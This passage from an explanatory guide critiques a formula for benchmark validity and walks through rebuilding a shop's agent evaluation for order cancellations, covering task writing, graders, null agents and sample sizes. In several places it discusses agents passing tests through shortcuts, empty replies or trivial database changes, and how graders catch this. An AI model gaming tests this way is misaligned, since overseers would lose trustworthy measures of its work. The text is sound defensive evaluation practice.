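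Caban calls the formula a conceptual bound rather than a proved theorem, and multiplying the values for the three stages is justified only under strong assumptions. Suppose that each value is the share of tasks that a stage leaves undamaged. If the faults at each stage are independent, 42% of the tasks come through all three stages intact. But the same tasks may cause trouble at every stage. For example, an angry customer with three problems is hard to write, simulate and grade. The share of intact tasks is 70% if the faults overlap completely and 25% if they never overlap, so it can be higher than the 42% that Caban's formula gives as a maximum. The only upper limit that always holds is the lowest of the three values, 70%.

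Caban's actual definitions are even harder to multiply. V₁ is the overlap between two distributions of tasks, V₂ is a correlation between two sets of results, and V₃ is a coefficient of agreement, so their product isn't a share of anything. Errors at different stages can also cancel out. If the simulated customer is too helpful and the grader too strict, the final score may still be about right.

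Stages can also share a bias if one company's models write the tasks, play the customer and judge the conversation, because they may all favour the same way of talking. Caban argues that validity estimates borrowed from other setups would then be too high, and recommends using models from different companies at each stage.

The published estimates also contain a mistake. For τ-bench's retail tasks, Caban uses a V₁ of 0.62, which comes from the do-nothing agent's 38% score on the airline tasks. That agent scored 6% on the retail tasks, so the same method gives a V₁ of 0.94. With Caban's V₂ of 0.88, this raises the product of the first two stages from 0.55 to 0.83. The V₁ for SWE-bench is the share of leaderboard entries that stayed the same after researchers added tests, not the share of sound tasks.

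Caban computes no total for any real benchmark, because V₃ is missing. Agreement between raters is meaningless for a program that checks a database, since the program gives the same verdict every time, though that verdict may be wrong. For example, a program that looks for the word "Paris" in answers about the capital of France will always accept a reply that Paris is not the capital. A more useful measure is how often the program wrongly passes or fails a trial, which the shop can estimate by asking its staff to judge a sample.

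The formula is still a reasonable guide to where to spend effort. Raising a stage from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the product by 20%, compared with 11% for raising one from 0.9 to 1.0. If a shop has an excellent grader but unrealistic customers, its builders should work on the customers.

### Rebuilding the cancellation test

The shop can now replace its 50 tasks. The numbers in this example are invented. As Gekker and colleagues advise, the managers start by writing down what they need to decide, which is whether the agent may change orders without supervision. They agree to allow this only if the agent succeeds on at least 95% of the shop's normal mix of requests, even at the low end of the margin of error, and never changes an order for the wrong person. This takes one meeting and stops people from choosing a threshold later to suit the agent they like.

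**Collecting requests.** An engineer draws 400 order requests at random from the past year, and a support staff member sorts them. About 360 are routine and 40 are hard. The team finds another 60 hard requests among the complaints. These may be harder than the typical hard request, so the score on hard tasks will probably be a little low. Starting from real requests guards against tasks that nobody needs. Sorting takes about 20 hours, and removing personal details takes additional time.

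*ARE-bench* (2026) turns researchers' recorded sessions with agents into tasks. It keeps only requests whose outcome a reviewer can check from the record. The shop will also have to leave out requests whose outcome it can't check this way, such as those from customers who mainly want to be heard. It should count the requests it leaves out, because the score won't apply to them.

**Writing tasks and reference solutions.** Support staff turn 300 of the routine requests and all 100 hard ones into tasks for the launch decision. They also write 40 tasks, based on the current agent's failures, that the engineers can use every day. For each task, one person writes a reference solution, and a colleague works out the right result from the request and the policy alone. If their results differ, they rewrite the task. They then check that a second correct solution passes and a wrong one fails.

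All this guards against wrong answer keys and unfair grading, and it takes more time than any other part of the project. At an hour per task, one person needs about 11 weeks. A script could produce thousands of tasks in an afternoon by changing names and products, but the tasks would mostly repeat one another.

**Grading the database.** Zhu and colleagues have three checks for graders of this type. The answer key should include every acceptable final state, so Dana's cancellation counts whatever reason the agent enters. The grader should also check data that should not change, such as Dana's earlier order. It should check enough details that a trivial change can't pass, so it looks for the refund and the stopped parcel as well as the word "cancelled". The harness restores the database before every trial, and the grader works on a copy that the agent can't reach.

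The database doesn't record whether Dana agreed to the cancellation, so a model reads the conversation and answers only that question. Anthropic recommends letting a model acting as judge reply "Unknown", and the shop's staff decide those cases. These precautions guard against shortcuts and false verdicts. They take about a week of engineering, plus more work whenever the shop changes its database.

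**Running an agent that does nothing.** An agent that sends only empty replies costs almost nothing to run. On the first try, it passes every task in which the right response is to refuse. Wang and colleagues treat any task that an empty reply can pass as faulty, while Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the trivial agent's score alongside other agents' scores. In this case, the shop can fix the tasks. Customers should at least hear why their request was refused, so the grader now also requires a correct explanation, and the empty agent scores zero. The engineers also try an agent that cancels whatever anyone asks it to, which should fail every refusal task. One of them then spends two days looking for other ways to score without helping customers.

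**Adding hard cases.** The team includes the 100 hard requests to detect an agent that can handle only easy customers. It pairs as many of these requests as possible with a routine version that differs in one respect.

Staff also play the customer in 50 tasks, the minimum Caban suggests for comparing simulated users with real people. This takes about eight hours. The staff aren't real customers, but they have dealt with many, including some whose English the simulator imitates badly. Fifty conversations will reveal only a large difference, but if there is one, the team has to rewrite the simulated customers before going on.

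**Choosing the number of tasks and trials.** Suppose the agent fails two of the 300 routine tasks and 20 of the 100 hard ones. Weighted by the real mix of requests, its success rate is 97.4%, and the low end of the 95% interval is about 95.6%, so it meets the threshold. With a quarter as many tasks and the same failure rates, the interval would be wider and the agent wouldn't meet the threshold. The shop runs each task four times to see whether the agent fails on the same requests each time. At 25 cents a conversation, the 1,600 trials cost $400, far less than the staff's time costs.

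An evaluation of this size can't show that the agent meets the managers' other condition. If the agent never changes an order for the wrong person in 400 different tasks, the shop can conclude only that this happens in fewer than about 0.75% of requests, which could still mean seven errors a day. Showing that it happens less than once a year would take more than a million trials. The shop should prevent the error by other means, for instance by making the cancellation tool require a code sent to the customer's email address.

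**Reading transcripts.** At these failure rates, about 88 of the 1,600 trials fail. Staff read the transcripts of all the failures and of 100 randomly chosen passes, which takes about 16 hours. They read the passes to catch shortcuts and lenient grading. If all 100 are sound, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all passes are false.

**Retiring tasks.** A task can leave the daily set of 40 once three consecutive versions of the agent have passed it in every trial. It then moves to the regression evaluation, and a task based on a newer failure replaces it.

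The 400 launch tasks need a different rule. Every three months, the shop replaces the oldest quarter of them with recent requests of the same kinds, regardless of how the agent scored. If it instead removed the tasks that the agent always passes, the rest would no longer represent its customers, and the success rate would fall even if the agent had not changed. The shop also corrects any task affected by a change of policy. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends giving the tasks, the environment and the answer keys a shared version number, so that nobody grades new tasks with old keys.

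Replacing the tasks takes about 100 hours a quarter, and the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. The engineers therefore run the previous agent on the new tasks too, to check whether a higher score comes from a better agent or an easier test.
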